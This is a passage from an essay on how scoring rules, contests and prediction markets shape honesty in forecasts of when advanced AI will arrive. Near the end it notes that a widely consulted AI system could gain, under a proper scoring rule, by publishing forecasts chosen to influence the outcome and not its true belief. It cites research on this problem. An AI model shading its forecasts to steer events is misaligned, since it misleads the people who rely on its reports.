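The proof assumes that the group is large, so that one person's answer barely changes the shares, and that people have independent evidence. It also assumes that they agree on what each other's opinions reveal. This agreement is doubtful for AI, where a sceptic may regard early dates as a fashion rather than evidence. Suppose Priya thinks the answer is No but has noticed that enthusiasm for AI is spreading faster than most forecasters realise. She expects Yes to be surprisingly common, so she earns more by answering Yes.

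Frank and co-authors found in 2017 that the method improved honesty in online surveys, as Karger and colleagues note. However, it asks people to choose from a list. To learn that Nadia's probability is 20%, a website would have to offer ranges of probability as answers, and enough people would have to choose each range to make its share of responses meaningful.

### Reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues' own method is easier to explain to forecasters. The organiser recruits people with strong track records, divides them into two groups that can't communicate, and pays each person more the closer their forecast is to the other group's median. Nadia has to predict what a group of careful, well-informed people will conclude. If she expects them to study the same evidence and reach the same view, her best guess at their median is her own forecast.

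In their mathematical model, each forecaster works to get an unbiased but imprecise estimate of the truth, and more work makes it more precise. Forecasters care somewhat about being right and somewhat about the prize. The best report is then a weighted average:

report = (a × estimate of the truth + π × expected report of the others) / (a + π)

where a measures how much the forecaster cares about the truth and π is the size of the prize. In the model both estimates are the same number, because a forecaster has no reason to expect the others to err in a particular direction. A larger prize therefore buys more effort without making anyone less honest.

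The two numbers differ when forecasters expect to disagree. Suppose an AI expert expects advanced AI to arrive in 2046 and thinks the other group's median forecast will be 2060. If she cares equally about reporting her true belief and winning the prize, she should report 2053. If the prize matters four times as much to her, she should report 2057. In this case, raising the prize moves her report further from what she believes.

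Private information creates the same problem. If Nadia has read an important article that the other group hasn't seen, she will score best by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large groups. If each of 50 people independently has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. This works for an obscure article, but an employee who has seen her laboratory's confidential test results can be fairly sure that nobody in the other group has seen them.

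### Testing reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on ten questions that would resolve within the month, about topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They recruited 1,479 people online and kept 1,284 after removing those who rushed, failed checks or gave impossible answers. For each question, participants gave five estimates, ranging from a value they thought the outcome had a 5% chance of falling below to one they thought it had a 95% chance of falling below. The experimenters told one group that the five forecasters closest to the outcomes would win $100 each. A second group could win the same prizes by coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group entered a random draw.

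The table shows each group's typical error, measured in standard deviations from the control group's mean. Lower numbers are better.

| What the prize depended on | People | Error of middle estimate | Error across all five estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| The outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| The superforecasters' forecasts | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| The outcomes (superforecasters only) | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

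On the middle estimates, which were the main measure, people scored against superforecasters did about as well as people scored against reality (p = 0.40). Across all five estimates they did worse (p = 0.03), improving on the control group by roughly two-thirds as much. The second result matters for forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, because much of the useful information is in how a forecaster spreads probability between early and late years. The two groups spent about 44 and 41 minutes on the survey, compared with 37 for the control group.

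This was a favourable test, because the superforecasters were competing to be closest to the outcomes, so participants could safely assume they would be trying to get the right answer. The experiment doesn't show what happens when both groups are paid only for predicting each other, on a question whose answer nobody can check.

A smaller study came closer to that. In August 2020, Karger and colleagues gave two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters two weeks to estimate how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under thirteen different policies. The teams never communicated, but their rankings of the policies by lives saved in 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. Of the 19 participants who completed an anonymous survey afterwards, twelve said they had always reported exactly what they believed, and seven said they sometimes hadn't, with an average difference of 15% between belief and report.

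Agreement between the teams did not guarantee accuracy. The forecasters' combined median, assuming no new policy, was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. Actual deaths were just under 379,000 in 2020 and almost 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In March 2022, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* for using reciprocal scoring in forecasts of threats to humanity's survival, where feedback on accuracy comes slowly. They wanted forecasters to predict each other's probabilities and which explanations others would find insightful.

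Later that year the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. One of its AI questions was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by 2030, 2050 or 2100. Another was when the first system would pass four tests, including a two-hour conversation with judges. According to Rose Hadshar, the organisers designed the four-month process to reward both accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. This gave forecasters with unusual evidence a reason to share it, which reciprocal scoring alone doesn't do.

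It would matter whose forecasts an organiser used as the standard, because the superforecasters' median date for the system was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other subject in the tournament. Karger and colleagues defend reciprocal scoring by assuming that people who work hard on a question expect others who work hard to reach the same answer, but these two groups still disagreed after four months of discussion.

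After the tournament, the institute ran a survey that offered no incentives for accuracy. One question, which appeared in both, asked how likely the world economy was to grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100. Superforecasters gave a median of about 3% both times. Among the experts who took the survey, the median was 16.9% in the tournament and 10% in the survey. This difference can't be attributed to the incentives, because only 10 of those experts answered the question in the tournament, compared with 58 in the survey, and ChatGPT was released between the two.

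### Self-resolving markets

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, adapt Hanson's market so that it never needs to learn the answer. People arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts, and each make one forecast of their own. After every forecast the market has a small, fixed chance of ending. When it ends, the last forecast takes the place of the truth:

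payment = b × [r × ln(new/old) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − new)/(1 − old))]

where r is the last forecast, "old" is the probability that a trader found and "new" is the one that she left.

In Hanson's version, Nadia gained $28.77 or lost $15.42 by raising the probability of general AI before 2030 from 30% to 40%, with b at $100. Here she receives an average of the two, weighted by the last forecast. If that forecast is 60%, she gains $11.09, and if it is 20%, she loses $6.58. Each YES share pays 60 cents or 20 cents instead of $1 or nothing. Because the payment depends only on forecasts, a sceptic who expects general AI in 2100 could collect this month instead of waiting until 2030.

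Honesty can be Nadia's best strategy because the last trader has seen everything she revealed and more. If everyone is honest, Nadia can't predict whether later evidence will push the probability up or down, so her belief is her best estimate of the final probability. But Nadia might gain by exaggerating, because the last trader sees her forecast. Forecasts that agree near 0% or 100% score better than forecasts that agree near 50%, so she has an incentive to push the last trader towards certainty.

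Srinivasan and colleagues prove that this temptation disappears once enough people with independent evidence have traded after her. The number needed depends on how finely graded the evidence is. Suppose each trader sees one clue, either encouraging or discouraging, and 70% of traders see an encouraging one if the answer is Yes and 30% if it is No. Six later forecasts are then enough to guarantee honesty, by their formula. If the clues instead come in four strengths, seen by 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of traders if the answer is Yes and in the reverse order if it is No, it takes 53.

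The last few traders have too few successors to be scored against, so the market pays them a flat fee. The market ends at random, so nobody knows in advance who these traders will be. If a sponsor needs six later forecasts to score each trader and wants an average of 20 traders to receive scored payments, the market should end with probability 1/26 after each forecast, which gives every trader about a 21% chance of receiving the flat fee. A fixed end point could remove the incentive to be honest. Miller and colleagues observe that the last rater in a line has nobody to be scored against and so no reason to be truthful, which removes the reason for the one before, and so on back to the first.

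The proof assumes that traders are rational, are indifferent to risk, and shared the same view before seeing their own evidence. Different evidence must lead to different beliefs, so that a trader's forecast reveals what evidence they saw. Each piece of evidence must also carry some information, but not too much. Srinivasan and colleagues say that ordinary prediction markets need much the same assumptions, apart from this last one.

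The hardest condition to meet for AI forecasts is that traders' evidence be independent given the true answer. Forecasters of general AI read the same benchmark results and announcements. If 53 people trade after Nadia on the strength of one METR report, together they add only one new piece of evidence, and her exaggeration may last until the market closes.

Srinivasan and colleagues call experiments the most important next step. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) rejects a project on scientific replication as evidence for self-resolving markets, because the traders had believed that real results would decide their pay. The project's markets predicted 75% of replication results correctly, and the researchers settled them on final prices when the replications took too long. The same review calls a self-resolving market a bubble with no fundamental value and finds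 no other reason to expect it to work.

### If everyone expects 2040

The bubble is easiest to see with reciprocal scoring. Suppose an organiser asks two groups for the year in which general AI will arrive, and pays each person $100 minus 25 cents times the square of the distance, in years, between their answer and the other group's median. Everyone expects everyone else to say 2040, perhaps because it is a round number.

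| Forecaster | Believes | Payment for saying so | Payment for saying 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 2030 | $75 | $100 |
| Omar | 2036 | $96 | $100 |
| Priya | 2060 | $0 | $100 |

All three forecasters say 2040, and so does everyone in the other group, for the same reason. They all collect the full prize, and the organiser learns nothing about what any of them believes. Even if every forecaster privately believed 2030, each would lose $25 by being the only one to say it. They would all keep their prize money even if general AI then arrived in 2031.

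Karger and colleagues illustrate the same problem with three people who estimate how many lives pandemics will take in the next century. They could all answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. If the prize depends only on agreement, none of them can gain by giving a different answer from the other two, and zero takes the least effort.

Self-resolving markets offer more protection, because anyone who just repeats the previous forecast earns nothing. But the first person to move the price to the convenient answer can still profit. Suppose a market on arrival before 2040 opens at 30% and everyone expects it to end at 90%. With b at $100, the first trader can move the price straight to 90% and make $79.42. Everyone after her does best by leaving the price alone. The sponsor has then paid $79.42, plus the flat fees, for a forecast that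 isn't based on evidence.

### How far the remedies go

Defenders reply that people can settle on the truth as easily as on a round number. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains this using the idea of a Schelling point, an answer that people choose without communicating because each expects the others to choose it. If forecasters all expect each other to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer becomes the Schelling point. This is plausible among people who take pride in their forecasting records, but less so where a well-known forecast already exists, such as Metaculus's median for general AI, because everyone can look it up in a minute and knows that everyone else can too.

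Separating the groups prevents friends from making a deal. Karger and colleagues also suggest keeping the members anonymous and scoring people against several groups, or against randomly chosen individuals. These measures would stop most cheating, but people could still settle on the same guess without communicating. Srinivasan and colleagues consider running two separate markets on the same question and scoring traders in one against forecasts in the other. Nadia then can't mislead the person she is scored against. But she is now tempted to shade her forecast towards what everyone believed at the start, and each market collects only half of the available information.

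A few forecasters known to be conscientious may also help. In the pandemic example, the prize requires all three people to agree exactly. One person who always does the serious work is enough if the other two know she is there and expect serious work to lead to a single answer, because they can win only by matching her. One person is not enough when the standard is the median of twelve forecasts. If one conscientious member says 2031 and the other eleven say 2040, the median is still 2040. Roughly half of the group would have to be conscientious, and the rest would have to know it.

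Organisers can mix in questions that will resolve soon. Forecasters would have to take every question seriously if they couldn't tell which answers would eventually be checked against the outcome. But they usually can tell when the questions are about dates, because a question about next year looks different from one about 2060. Questions that resolve soon are still useful for choosing whom to recruit. An organiser could also base part of the reward for a long-term question on its eventual outcome, but a small part gives forecasters little reason to report what they believe. Suppose Nadia believes 60% and expects the other group to say 20%. If her penalty is one-tenth her squared error against the outcome and nine-tenths her squared error against the other group's forecast, she minimises her expected penalty by reporting 24%.

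The strongest remedy is to score people against a panel whose own pay depends on the outcome, as in the 2021 experiment. If a question resolves in a month, the organiser can pay hundreds of people immediately, and only the panel has to wait. For general AI, the panel would face the long wait that the method was meant to avoid. Srinivasan and colleagues allow for a panel that needs no such payment, made up of trusted people who make the last few forecasts in the market. Everyone before them can then expect those forecasts to be honest, and so has reason to be honest too. The organiser would need six such people in the simplest example above and 53 in the other, and would have to trust them without being able to check their answers. Miller and colleagues raised a similar objection to having people rate other people's ratings, which in their view only moves the problem of motivating honest work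 up one level.

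## When forecasters care about rank, reputation or the outcome

A proper scoring rule makes honesty the best strategy for forecasters who want the highest expected score, but most also want other things. A contestant wants to finish first, an AI company's employee may own shares or already know the answer, and a campaigner may want the public to expect AI sooner than she does.

### When only first place pays

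Suppose Nadia and Omar forecast whether a system meeting the general AI criteria will exist by the end of 2027, and whoever has the lower Brier loss wins $100. Nadia believes 20% and knows that Omar will report 10%. If she reports 20%, she wins only if the system exists, so she has a 20% chance of winning. If she reports 9%, she wins if it doesn't exist, so she has an 80% chance. The false report raises her expected Brier loss from 0.160 to 0.172, but the prize depends only on whose loss is lower.

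Omar can reason the same way and go below 9%. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) models forecasters who care about both their score and beating a rival, and finds that they should typically exaggerate towards 0% or 100%. Readers who take these forecasts at face value will think the forecasters are overconfident, even if their private beliefs are accurate. Readers can correct for the exaggeration only if they know how much each forecaster cares about winning.

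In a larger field, the best lie may be in the opposite direction. Suppose Nadia has nine rivals. Five report 0.1%, the lowest probability Metaculus allows, and the other four report between 5% and 40%. Her honest 20% can't win, because the five beat her if the system doesn't exist and the forecaster at 40% beats her if it does. Joining the five gives her a sixth of an 80% chance of winning, or about 13%. Reporting 41%, the highest forecast in the contest, gives her a 20% chance, so it is her best option even though she thinks early arrival is unlikely.

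Some contestants choose their entries strategically. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) quotes the winner of a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball games. He modelled both the games and what his competitors would submit, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

Misstating a forecast to win a contest helps less when there are more questions. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a forecaster who knows the true probability distribution for each of five questions and competes against 30 less accurate people. She finishes in the top three 13.5% of the time if she is honest, and 17.3% of the time if she misstates her uncertainty on two questions. With about ten questions, she gains much less by distorting her forecast on one of them. But in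 another of their simulations, with 30 questions and 100 contestants, the perfect forecaster still reached the top five only about 10% of the time, compared with about 15% for some people whose forecasts were slightly off. Their errors made their scores more variable, which helps anyone who needs an unusually high score.

### Giving the prize by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for choosing the winner can always make an honest report strictly better than every alternative. Such a contest has finitely many possible results, but a forecaster can report infinitely many probabilities, so some false reports must do as well as the true one.

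Their remedy is to draw the winner at random, with better odds for better forecasts. On a single question with n contestants,

chance of winning = 1/n + (1/n) × (your score − average score of the others)

where the score is 1 minus the Brier loss, or any other proper score that stays between 0 and 1. They took the subtraction from Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, and Metaculus's Peer score uses the same idea. In the contest with Omar, Nadia's honest 20% now gives her a 50.5% chance of the $100, and 9% gives her 49.9%. With several questions, the organiser averages each person's chances across them.

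Honesty is then the best strategy whatever the other contestants report, whether or not the questions are related, and even for people who dislike risk. The most accurate forecaster also has the best chance of winning.

The drawback is that accuracy improves the odds of winning very little. With n forecasters, nobody's chance can exceed 2/n. In a contest with 100 people, someone with an average Brier loss of 0.10, when the others average 0.20, wins 1.1% of the time instead of 1%. Few people would spend a month on research for such a small increase. The method also can't use an unbounded log score, because a large enough loss would make someone's chance of winning negative.

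A second version holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent questions grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win. But Witkowski and colleagues prove that contestants do best by forecasting honestly only for the case where they believe the questions are independent. They also show that no contest can reliably find the best forecaster when questions may be linked, since fifty questions that always have the same answer give no more evidence of skill than one.

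### Metaculus's squared scores

Metaculus splits its tournament prizes among many people. Under rules it introduced in March 2024, it adds up each forecaster's Peer scores over all questions and divides the money in proportion to the square of that total. Forecasters with a negative total get nothing. Metaculus calls the method "essentially proper" for a tournament with enough independent questions.

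To see why the number matters, write S for Nadia's total. The average of a square is

expected S² = (expected S)² + variance of S.

If a forecaster's prize is proportional to the square of her total score, her expected prize depends on the square of her expected total plus the variance of that total. An honest forecast maximizes the squared expected total if that total is positive, but a bolder forecast can increase the variance. With N similar, independent questions, the squared expected total grows with N² and the variance only with N, so the incentive to make bolder forecasts weakens as the tournament gets longer.

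This effect can fade slowly. Suppose Nadia thinks the probability is 30% on every question, and the other forecasters' average log score equals that of a 20% forecast. The table gives the probability she should report to maximise her expected prize, assuming she reports the same one on every question and her own score barely changes the total of everyone's squared scores.

| Independent questions | Report with the highest expected prize | Expected prize, compared with reporting 30% |
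|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 15.7 times as large |
| 20 | about 44% | 1.9 times as large |
| 100 | about 34% | 1.14 times as large |
| 1,000 | about 30.4% | 1.003 times as large |

If all the questions have the same answer, the first row applies however many questions there are. Nadia would enter 99.9% on every question. She would have a 70% chance of losing about 670 points on each one and a 30% chance of finishing with a very large total, and she can't lose money either way.

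Questions about AI fall somewhere between these extremes. A tournament might ask whether a model will pass a certain mathematics test, how long a task AI agents will complete and how much revenue the leading company will report. A breakthrough could raise all three answers, and a chip shortage could lower them. A single METR estimate of Anthropic's pace led everyone in Kokotajlo's group to move their dates earlier. Even weak correlations matter. If every pair of Nadia's scores has a correlation of 0.1, adding more questions can never reduce the reward for boldness below its level with ten independent questions.

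Metaculus gives less weight to questions that it finds highly correlated with others in the same tournament. This stops one cluster of questions from deciding the prizes, but twenty versions of a question still aren't twenty separate tests. The temptation is weaker in practice than in the table, because other bold forecasters would also win prizes after a surprise and Nadia would have to share the money with them. The present rule is also better than the previous one, which made prizes proportional to the exponential of a log-based score, multiplied by the share of the time that a forecaster had taken part. If the logarithm was the natural one, the exponential cancels it on a single question. The payment is then proportional to the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, which rewards everyone for claiming certainty.

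### Points for taking part

Rheingans-Yoo and Mowshowitz accepted that Metaculus's old points system rewarded honest probabilities, but objected that people could earn points by guessing on everything. Astral Codex Ten contrasted this with PredictIt, a real-money political market, where someone who picked random numbers on a thousand questions would lose a lot of money.

Anthony Aguirre, a founder of Metaculus, replied in February 2021 in *A primer on the Metaculus scoring rule*. As Astral Codex Ten summarises his defence, Metaculus becomes more useful as people make more forecasts, so it should reward them slightly for taking part and much more for being right. People who only wanted points would do best by copying the existing forecast, which would leave it unchanged. Astral Codex Ten described this as somewhat reassuring but still discouraging, because careful guesses would earn fewer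 points than the boring strategy of copying.

Copying does more harm when the news changes. Suppose 100 people have copied a forecast of 30%, and 50 attentive people then raise theirs to 50%. An ordinary median stays at 30%. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight. This helps, but Sempere and Lawsen still expect copying to make the crowd slower to react, since people who copy to save effort probably don't update often.

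Metaculus points used to combine a score against chance with a score against other forecasters. In 2023 Metaculus replaced them with separate Baseline and Peer scores. This ended the free points for guessing and gave people who concentrate on a few questions their own ranking, based on average Peer score.

Metaculus tried several versions of its Peer ranking. When it first ranked people by their average score, the winners had answered fewer than five questions and been extremely lucky. When it required at least 30 questions, the winners had answered barely more than 30. It settled on a rule that anyone with fewer than 40 questions gets a score of zero for each missing one. It also rejected medals for periods of three and six months, because people would have won too many of them by luck. Medals go to roughly the top 5%, so someone just below the cutoff still has a reason to gamble.

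### Copying the crowd

Even after the 2023 change, forecasters could still score well by copying the Community Prediction, because it usually beats both chance and the average forecaster. Sempere and Lawsen prove a version of this for the Brier score. Suppose two people forecast 10% and 50%, and a third, who knows nothing about the question, enters their average of 30%. Her loss is 0.49 against their average of 0.53 if the answer is Yes, and 0.09 against 0.13 if it is No, so she does 0.04 better either way. Either Sempere or Lawsen, then among Metaculus's top 50 forecasters, thought that someone who copied the median without thinking could reach the top 100 within a few months under the old points.

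Metaculus used to score tournaments with the Relative score, which compared each forecast with the median of the others, so anyone who copied the crowd scored about zero. But the median is so hard to beat that most people's scores were negative, which Metaculus says many found demoralising. The Peer score encourages more people to take part, but it also rewards some of them for copying the crowd.

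While the crowd's forecast is hidden, forecasters have to do some of the work themselves. The hidden period normally lasts two or three days, but it can last weeks on some tournament questions. Metaculus can also make that period count for half or all of a forecaster's coverage, which is the share of a question's lifetime for which they had a forecast in place. Hiding can no longer help with the general AI question, because its Community Prediction is already public. Some of the 1,900 people who contributed to it may have copied it, and each copy makes the crowd look larger without adding a judgement.

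### Choosing questions and keeping secrets

Other incentives affect which questions honest forecasters choose to answer. If a website ranks people by their average Brier loss, they can improve their average fastest by answering easy questions. Sempere and Lawsen show that a forecaster with an average loss of 0.09 should skip every question whose probability lies between 10% and 90%, even if she knows that probability exactly. She should therefore avoid forecasting whether general AI will arrive by 2030, which the Metaculus crowd puts somewhere near 50%. Sempere and Lawsen suggest treating anyone who skips a question as if they had entered the crowd's median.

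Contests also discourage people from sharing what they know. Metaculus once ran a tournament on AI progress with $50,000 in prizes, and the organisers had to require at least three comments from each participant in later rounds. One of the site's ten best forecasters told Sempere and Lawsen about commenting less over time, "especially on tournaments with monetary rewards". Nine of the ten had left comments on 21% or fewer of the questions they forecast. Readers of AI forecasts often want the reasons more than the number, so losing the reasons may be worse than having forecasts exaggerated by a few points. An organiser can encourage the members of a team to talk to each other by paying them for their joint accuracy.

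Someone could also cheat on comparative scores by opening extra accounts and submitting terrible forecasts from them, which would raise the score of their main account. If Nadia and nine rivals have all given the right date a density of 17.9, their Peer scores are zero. One fake account that gave it the minimum density of 0.01 would raise all ten scores by about 37 points. With 1,900 forecasters, it would raise each score by only 0.2 points.

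The same critics found an improper scoring rule at Good Judgment Open, whose best forecasters can become official superforecasters. The rule averaged scores only up to the question's resolution, which rewards the early exaggeration that Metaculus's truncation rule prevents. In their example, a forecaster who believed an event had a 10% chance did best by reporting 74%. Good Judgment told them that it already knew about the problem and that the platform its superforecasters use has a proper rule.

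Reputation can outweigh all of these rewards. A forecaster can enter several contests, make an extreme forecast in each and advertise only the one she wins. Sempere and Lawsen suggest keeping winners anonymous, but the organiser may then have to offer more money to make up for the lost fame.

### Advocates

Suppose the website pays Nadia $100 minus $100 times her Brier loss, and she also wants the public to take the possibility of early AI more seriously. Reporting ten percentage points above her belief costs her $1 on average. If each extra point in her published forecast is worth 20 cents to her, she gains $2 from those ten points, and no other exaggeration would leave her better off. Someone who values each point of reduction at 20 cents will report ten points too low.

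Using the median of a crowd's forecasts limits the damage dishonest forecasters can do. If 100 newcomers joined 1,900 forecasters of equal weight and all claimed that general AI was certain to arrive by 2030, the published probability would move only from the middle of the original forecasts, ranked from lowest to highest, to the one about 53% of the way up. The shift would be larger on Metaculus, which gives newer forecasts more weight, but one campaigner acting alone would have hardly any noticeable effect.

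An advocate who pushes a market's price away from her own belief expects to lose money to the traders who correct it. In Hanson's market with b at $100, if she believes the probability is 30% and pushes the price from 30% to 60%, she expects to lose $18.38. The next trader who believes 30% can expect to gain the same amount by pushing the price back. Misleading the other traders is cheaper. Sempere and Lawsen describe a poll of doubtful origin that showed the musician Kid Rock leading Michigan's 2018 Senate race. The next day, the price of a bet on the sitting senator fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 on PredictIt before recovering to 70. Whoever released the poll may have been joking rather than trading, but a false leak about an AI laboratory's test results could move prices in the same way.

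### Company insiders

Staff at AI companies know things they could profit from in prediction markets. In early 2026 OpenAI told employees that it had dismissed one of them for using confidential information on prediction markets, including Polymarket. Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed neither the person's name nor the bets. The financial data firm Unusual Whales had found 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts, on events such as the releases of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. In one cluster, 13 new accounts staked over $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI unveiled its web browser. The timing suggests inside knowledge, but nobody has publicly tied those accounts to OpenAI staff.

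In May 2026, American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with making more than $1.2 million on Polymarket by using unpublished data on the year's most popular searches, according to the Associated Press' *Google employee charged with using confidential search data to make $1.2 million* (2026). His lawyers asked the court in September to dismiss the charges, as Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) reports. The bets were not about when advanced AI will arrive, but employees have the same opportunity wherever their company holds the answer to a traded question.

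Insiders can make prices more accurate, and Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* says prediction markets have courted them for that reason. The benefit is probably small for forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. An employee who buys a few hours before a launch gives the public only a few hours' warning, and she has a reason to hide what she knows until she has finished buying.

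The problem is worse when an insider can decide the outcome, because even if she reports her forecast honestly, the reward gives her a reason to change the event she is supposed to predict. In April 2026, a contract that pays $1 if OpenAI announces AGI before 2030 cost 44 cents. An executive who bought at that price and could bring about the announcement would make 56 cents a share, whatever the technology could do. One who had bet against it would profit from delaying the announcement until 2030. On a scoring website, the same executive could enter a confident forecast and then make it come true.

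### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can also affect the outcome simply because people read it. In his 1956 work on proper scoring rules, McCarthy explicitly assumed that neither the forecaster nor the person asking could influence the event, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) showed that without this assumption, a strictly proper rule can reward experts for manipulating the world through their predictions.

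Suppose investors follow Nadia's published forecast of the chance that general AI arrives by 2030, and a higher forecast attracts money that speeds up research. The chance would be 24% if she published 0%, and it rises by two percentage points for every ten she adds. Her honest forecast is 30%, because if she publishes 30%, the chance is 30%. But she does best under the Brier score by publishing 23.3%, which lowers the chance to 28.7% and her expected loss from 0.2100 to 0.2073. This forecast is less accurate, but it moves the chance further from 50%, which makes the outcome easier to predict and reduces her expected loss by more than the inaccuracy adds.

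If governments respond to a high forecast by slowing AI down, she has the opposite incentive. Suppose the chance of arrival by 2030 is 36% if she publishes a forecast of 0%, and falls by two percentage points for every ten she adds to her forecast. The honest forecast is again 30%, but she now does best by publishing 32.9%, because the higher forecast makes arrival by 2030 less likely.

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove that when a forecast influences the outcome, the report with the best expected score is almost never one the forecaster would still believe after publishing it. For a yes/no question under the Brier score, the gap between the report and the resulting chance is at most the strength of the influence times the report's distance from 50%. In the first example, this limit is 0.2 × 26.7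 = 5.3 points, which is exactly the gap, before rounding, between the report of 23.3% and the resulting chance of 28.7%.

For yes/no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues can design proper rules that make the gap between the best report and the resulting probability as small as they like, provided they know a limit on the forecaster's influence. But the stakes under these rules vary enormously. An expert might have millions of dollars at risk when the probability is near two-thirds and a few cents when it is near a half. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper rule can remove the problem, and a question about the year of arrival has many more than three. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the average difference between the best report and the resulting probabilities was equivalent to moving about seven percentage points from one outcome to another.

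The problem shrinks when no single forecaster has much influence. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if every trader is small, the market settles near a forecast that remains accurate after people see it. One of the 1,900 people on Metaculus can hardly change the public number, let alone the date of general AI. A famous researcher has more influence. So would an AI system that millions of people consulted, the case that prompted the paper.

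Such a forecaster could instead treat the effect of her last forecast as fixed and publish what she now believes. If Nadia starts at 50% in the first example, the chance becomes 34%. When she publishes 34%, it becomes 30.8%, and when she publishes 30.8%, it becomes 30.2%. Soon her forecast and the chance agree at 30%. But some situations have more than one honest answer. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper forecasts a run on a bank, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money after seeing the number. Because of this, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each prove accurate. Repeated honest updates lead to 10% if the first forecast is below 60%, and to 90% if it is above.

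## What a reward is worth if it comes late or in a changed world

Suppose every trader in a market believes that general AI has a 60% chance of arriving within five years. The market pays out only at the end of the five years, and a savings account earns 4% a year. The obvious price for a YES share is 60 cents. But 60 cents in the savings account would grow to 73 cents, while the share will pay only 60 cents on average. A buyer who plans to hold the share to the end will therefore offer at most

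0.60 / 1.04⁵ = $0.49.

People who bet against arrival face the same problem. A NO share will pay 40 cents on average, which is worth 33 cents today, and it costs 33 cents only when a YES share costs 67. So buyers of YES shares offer at most 49 cents, sellers want at least 67, and any price in between is consistent with the same belief.

### How far apart traders have to be

Economists call the return that traders give up elsewhere an opportunity cost. It grows the longer traders wait to be paid, as the table shows for traders who all put the probability at 60% and can earn 4% a year on their savings.

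| Years until payment | Most that buyers offer | Least that sellers accept | Difference in beliefs needed for a trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.58 | $0.62 | 4 points |
| 5 | $0.49 | $0.67 | 22 points |
| 10 | $0.41 | $0.73 | 48 points |
| 25 | $0.23 | $0.85 | no difference is enough |

The last column is for two people who disagree and want to bet against each other. With a five-year wait, someone who gives general AI a 60% chance of arriving can agree on a price only with someone who gives it 38% or less. Money in the savings account doubles in about 18 years. If the wait is longer than that, even someone certain that general AI will arrive would pay less than 50 cents for a YES share, and someone certain that it won't would pay less than 50 cents for a NO share. The two have to put up $1 between them, so they can't make a deal.

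Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, derive the general rule for traders who care only about their average return. If a dollar grows to β dollars by the time the market pays, a trader who sees a price of x neither buys nor sells when her belief lies between

1 − (1 − x)β and xβ.

At a price of 60 cents and a wait of five years, traders who put the probability between 51% and 73% have no reason to trade. An automated market maker of the kind Manifold uses always quotes a price, but it doesn't give these traders a reason to move it. Only traders who expect to sell within a few weeks can ignore most of the cost of waiting.

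### Why distant prices drift towards 50%

Opportunity cost also pushes prices in one direction. In *Long-Term Prediction Markets*, Antweiler attributes this to the two sides having to risk different amounts of money.

A YES share that pays $1 in one year if an event happens costs 20 cents. Nadia believes the probability is 22%, so she expects a 10% return from buying YES. Omar believes it is 18%, so he would have to pay 80 cents for a NO share worth 82 cents on average, a return of only 2.5%. Both think the price is wrong by two cents, but if savings earn 4%, Nadia trades and Omar doesn't. When people like Omar stay away, the price rises above what traders believe on average. When the price is above 50 cents, YES shares cost more than NO shares, so the optimists stay away and the price falls below the average belief.

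The effect is largest near 0% and 100%. With a five-year wait and 4% interest, nobody who plans to hold to the end will pay more than 82 cents for a YES or NO share, however certain they are. The price of YES should therefore stay between 18 and 82 cents. Even if every trader thought that general AI couldn't arrive within five years, the market could still show an 18% chance.

Real traders don't keep to these limits. Page and Clemen found trades close to 0 and 100 cents in markets with a year or more to run, and prices at those extremes seemed fairly accurate. Their model can't explain this. They suggest that some traders at those prices enjoy gambling or want to influence people who see the price. Both motives are reasons for caution in using the price as a forecast.

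### The bias in real markets

To test the theory, Page and Clemen used about 513,000 trades in 1,787 markets on Intrade, an online exchange. The markets opened between 2002 and 2007 and covered sport, politics and other events. If prices were accurate probabilities, about 20% of the events priced at 20 cents would have happened.

| Price | Events that happened, all markets | Events that happened, political markets |
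|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | 15.3% | 10.9% |
| 80 cents | 87.4% | 92.8% |

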